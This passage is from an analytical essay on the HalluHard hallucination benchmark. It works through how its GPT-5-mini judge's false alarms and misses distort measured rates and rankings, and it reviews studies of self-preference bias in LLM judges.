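But the argument explains fewer of the errors than it seems to. If the team scored the judge only on claims where the students agreed, then two students had independently reached the opposite verdict on each of the 12 claims it got wrong. A third person might still have sided with the judge on some of them, and on the Dweck claim the judge followed the published rules more closely than the students did. A fairer test would ask the annotators to apply the judge's written instructions. Disagreements would then show where the judge had misapplied its rules, rather than where people would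 have chosen different rules.

### How mistakes change the rate

An agreement rate does not directly show how far the published hallucination rates are off. That depends on two kinds of mistake. Let *r* be the true share of hallucinated claims, *f* the share of sound claims that the judge wrongly rejects, and *m* the share of unsound claims that it wrongly accepts. The measured rate is then

measured rate = *r*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *r*)*f*.

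Suppose the judge errs on 12 percent of hallucinated claims and 12 percent of non-hallucinated ones, an assumption chosen to resemble the 12 percent disagreement in the research study. A true hallucination rate of 20 percent would then appear as 0.2 × 0.88 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 27 percent, and a true rate of 80 percent would appear as 73 percent. The errors pull every score towards 50 percent, so good models look worse than they are, bad models look better, and a real gap of 60 points shrinks to 46.

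The published scores show that the real mistakes can't be this evenly balanced, at least for research questions. If the judge rejects unsound claims more often than sound ones, the formula limits every measured rate to between *f* and 1 − *m*. If *m* were 12 percent, no model could score above 88 percent, yet nine configurations did. GPT-5-nano reached 96.9 percent, so the judge missed at most about 3 percent of that model's unsound claims. Claude Opus 4.5 with search scored 29.6 percent, so the judge wrongly rejected at most about 30 percent of that model's sound claims.

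These limits allow for many more false alarms than missed errors, as one would expect from a judge with such strict rules. Suppose the judge misses 3 percent of unsound claims and rejects 20 percent of sound ones. This would produce the observed 12 percent disagreement if a little under half of the claims in the sample were unsound. The judge would then report a true rate of 80 percent unsound claims as 82 percent, but a true rate of 20 percent as 35 percent. The research score of 29.6 percent for Opus 4.5 with search would correspond to a true rate of only about 12 percent.

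Nobody knows whether the judge's mistakes are this lopsided. The calculation also treats the judge as equally accurate for every model, although GPT-5-nano's errors may be cruder and easier to catch than those of Opus. Still, it shows that false alarms affect the best models' scores the most, because most of their claims are sound and only sound claims can be wrongly rejected. For weak models, the judge could reject a fifth of the sound claims and barely change the score.

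### Whether the judge favours its relatives

GPT-5-mini judged all 17 configurations. Seven of these are OpenAI models, including GPT-5-mini itself, run with less reasoning. It also wrote the research and medical seed questions. There is some reason to worry about bias, because research has found that many automatic judges rate their own answers, or those of related models, too highly.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) is the closest parallel to HalluHard. They studied judges that give yes-or-no verdicts on single criteria instead of choosing between answers. For each of 12 judges, they measured how often the judge wrongly passed criteria that an answer had failed. They divided this error rate on the judge's own answers by the rate on unrelated models' answers. A judge that wrongly passes 6 percent of the criteria its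 own answers failed and 4 percent of those unrelated models' answers failed has a ratio of 1.5. An unbiased judge has a ratio of 1.

GPT-5 had a ratio of 20 on programming problems, where test programs determined the right verdicts. GPT-5 was right in 97 percent of its verdicts there, so the ratio compares small numbers of mistakes. The ratio might also have been high because GPT-5's answers were harder to judge. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by difficulty. The ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and fell to zero in the easiest. When the criteria were simple instructions such as "no commas", GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, with a confidence interval that included 1.

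On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by people, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than its general leniency would explain. But it scored GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, 1.5 points lower and Claude Sonnet 4.5 two points higher. The two Llama judges scored their own answers more harshly than those of unrelated models. The reference verdicts came from a majority vote of five other judges, not from people. The study did not include GPT-5-mini, and these results do not show whether it would favour GPT-5.2.

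Other studies have found judges favouring models from their own family. Awuni and colleagues had judges from four open-weight families, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi, choose between pairs of answers, and no judge saw its own answers. Gemma's answers received 54.3 percent of the available support from the Gemma judge and 45.9 percent from the others, a difference of 8.4 points. Llama's advantage was the smallest, at 3.4 points. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but a Qwen judge marked its family down by 2.8.

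The instructions for HalluHard's judge have no field for the target model's name, but in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, hiding the names removed only about 8 percent of judges' bias toward related models. One possible reason is that judges prefer text they find predictable. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned, on average, about twice the probability to the words in a related model's answer as to those in an unrelated model's. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated bias by 61 percent, although the analysis cannot establish that predictability caused the bias.

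HalluHard's procedure probably limits self-preference. In the three domains with citations, the judge compares a short extract with a source, so it sees less of the model's style and has firmer evidence for its verdict. Pombal and colleagues also found less self-preference on criteria about accuracy than on criteria about communication. In coding, however, the judge reads the target model's whole answer, which makes bias more likely.

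HalluHard's scores alone cannot show whether the judge favors related models, because those models may score well simply because they are good. Awuni and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared each judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers. Qwen seemed biased by 16 points and Yi not at all, but Qwen had written the best answers and Yi the worst. When the researchers instead compared different judges on the same family's answers, both Qwen and Yi showed a bias of 7.6 points. The comparison of judges in *HalluHard* doesn't answer the question either, because it doesn't report agreement separately for OpenAI's models and other companies' models.

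A bias of a few points in the judge would affect some of the benchmark's comparisons more than others. Without search, GPT-5.2-thinking is about six points ahead of Opus 4.5 on average. The judge is itself an OpenAI model, and a bias of that size toward OpenAI's models could produce the gap by itself. With search, Opus 4.5 is eight points ahead of GPT-5.2-thinking, and a bias toward OpenAI's models would mean that its true lead is larger.

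Giving the same claims to judges from several companies is the obvious way to check for self-preference. In experiments by Pombal and colleagues, a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced self-preference without removing it, and was at least as accurate as any of the five alone. The improvement came mainly from including good judges, and less from using different families. More reasoning did not reduce self-preference in their tests on simple instructions, so raising GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort may not help.

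### Whether the rankings hold

Using one judge for every model has an advantage, which is that a consistent judge can rank models correctly even if its percentages are wrong. The formula for the measured rate can be rearranged as

measured rate = *f* + (1 − *m* − *f*)*r*.

If *f* and *m* are the same for every model and add up to less than 1, a higher true rate always gives a higher measured rate, so the models stay in the correct order apart from sampling error. This supports HalluHard's broad findings, such as the fall in hallucinations from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5.2, more strongly than it supports any single percentage.

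The ranking of models can change if the judge makes more mistakes about one model than another. Suppose model A has a true hallucination rate of 30 percent and model B 33 percent, and the judge misses 12 percent of the unsound claims from each. If it wrongly rejects 12 percent of A's sound claims, because A cites books that are hard to find online, but only 5 percent of B's, the measured rates are 35 percent for A and 32 percent for B, so the better model ranks lower. Family bias or a difference in how many details each model puts in its citations would have the same effect. Such a reversal is plausible between models a few points apart, but not between Opus 4.5 with and without search, which are 30 points apart.

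The team that built the judge ran both human studies. There appears to be no published independent replication of either study, and no detailed critique of the judge. A replication would need about 160 independent claims to measure agreement of around 88 percent to within five points, and at the students' pace, judging them would take 13 or 14 hours per domain. If those claims included medical ones and came from several companies' models, the results would also show whether the judge makes more mistakes about some models than others, although detecting small differences would take more claims.
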